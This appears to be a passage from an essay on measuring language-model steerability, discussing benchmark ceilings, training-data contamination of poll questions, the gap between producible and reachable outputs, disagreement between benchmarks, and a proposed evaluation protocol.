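The simple prompt scored above 9 on three traits, but only 7.18 on neuroticism and 6.31 on openness. The more detailed prompt raised both above 9. A model with 8 billion parameters already scores 9.43 with the detailed prompt, so the benchmark is of little use for measuring stronger models. Wei and colleagues also built a new benchmark with a wider range of situations, but it leaves little more room for higher scores, since the detailed prompt scored 9.10 on it and fine-tuning scored 9.27.

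High scores don't prove that the models portray personality accurately, because the judge gives the most points for the strongest expression of a trait, and a caricature can get full marks. A test that asked for moderate levels of a trait, with ratings of real people as the reference, would be harder and leave more room for improvement.

### Questions the model has already seen

Public polls are grounded in real people's answers, but the results may be in models' training data. Axios, for example, published Democrats' answers to Pew's question about guns. A model that has memorized the article can reproduce those figures without being able to predict Democrats' answers to a new question.

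Recalling old poll results is enough for a model used to report what Democrats thought in 2017, but it is misleading if the model is meant to replace a new survey. Rewording the questions detects a model that has memorised exact sentences, but not one that has learned the result from a news article. Testing the model on a poll conducted after its training data ends is a better check. If its error is 0.10 on old questions and 0.20 on new ones about similar subjects, memory is a likely reason, although opinion may also have changed. The error of a baseline that repeats the old results would show how much opinion changed.

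Chen and colleagues chose posts from 2024 partly to limit overlap with the models' training data. This stops working as newer models train on later data, and the questions are now public.

### What a user can obtain

Researchers write the prompts in nearly all these benchmarks, so a good score doesn't guarantee that an ordinary user could get the same result. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate what a model can produce from what people can get it to produce. Let $r^*$ be the value to the user of the best possible output, $r_m^*$ the value of the best output that model $m$ can produce, and $r$ the value of what the user actually gets. Then

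$$r^* - r = (r^* - r_m^*) + (r_m^* - r).$$

If these values are 10, 9 and 5, the user falls five points short of the ideal. One point is due to the limits of the model, and the other four to the difficulty of steering it.

To measure the second part alone, the researchers used outputs the model had already produced as goals. They had five language models rewrite news headlines in a particular style, then showed 62 people the original and rewritten versions. Each person had five attempts to get the same model to produce the rewritten headline, without using any word that was in the rewrite but not in the original. Other people rated the results and were very satisfied only 17 percent of the time. They judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first in 47 percent of cases, so retrying didn't reliably help.

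The ban on words made the task harder than normal use, and few users need one exact headline. The study also tested steering toward styles rather than values, and its models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced. Even so, it supports the earlier caution about treating the range of positions a model can reach on the Political Compass as evidence of control.

In a larger study with image models, people's best attempt was better than their first. As a control, a language model rewrote the first prompt without seeing the goal, and this achieved 52 percent of the same improvement. Much of the apparent skill in steering therefore came from having several tries, an advantage that OpinionQA's best-of-three scoring also gives.

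### Do benchmarks agree?

A brief search found no study that correlates models' rankings across several steerability benchmarks. STEER-BENCH and SteerEval have two models in common, which they rank in opposite orders. On STEER-BENCH, Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B by 61.3 to 55.5 percent when given the forum's name and examples. On SteerEval, with three examples in the prompt, Llama averaged 3.35 and Qwen 3.24. Two models are far too few to draw a conclusion, and the benchmarks have different targets, but the reversal is a reason not to treat either score as a measure of general steerability.

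Related work also gives mixed results. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) ranks steering methods by several kinds of side effect. The rankings agreed fairly well with each other on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model but less well on a 2-billion-parameter one, and the ranking by needless refusals often differed from the others. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compares general alignment benchmarks with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on their replies. All the benchmarks matched the Chatbot Arena ranking less closely than their developers had reported at release.

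Benchmark developers can at least check whether their own datasets give consistent results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures how readily harmful training data corrupts a model, ranks its models separately on 13 datasets. The correlation between two datasets' rankings averaged 0.80 but was as low as 0.33 for one pair. Two researchers who each used only one dataset from that pair could have reached quite different conclusions.

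### A protocol

A benchmark that passes all five tests is feasible for a pair of groups that disagree:

1. Write 60 new questions, using a small pilot survey to find ones on which the groups differ. Have 300 members of each group answer them, and keep the results unpublished until the models have been tested. At 15 minutes each and $12 an hour, the 600 answers cost $1,800.
2. Before the questions exist, have other members describe their outlook in their own words. Steer the models with these descriptions, with the group's name alone, and with a placebo.
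3. Split each group's respondents at random. One half provides the target, and the distance between the halves provides the human score. Add the usual baselines and vary the answer format.
4. Try a simple prompt on a strong current model. If it already comes as close to the target as the other half of the respondents does, write harder questions before testing anything else.
5. Rank at least ten models, then rank them again on free-text answers to different questions, with group members checking the judge. Report the correlation between the rankings. With only five models, two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7 percent of the time.
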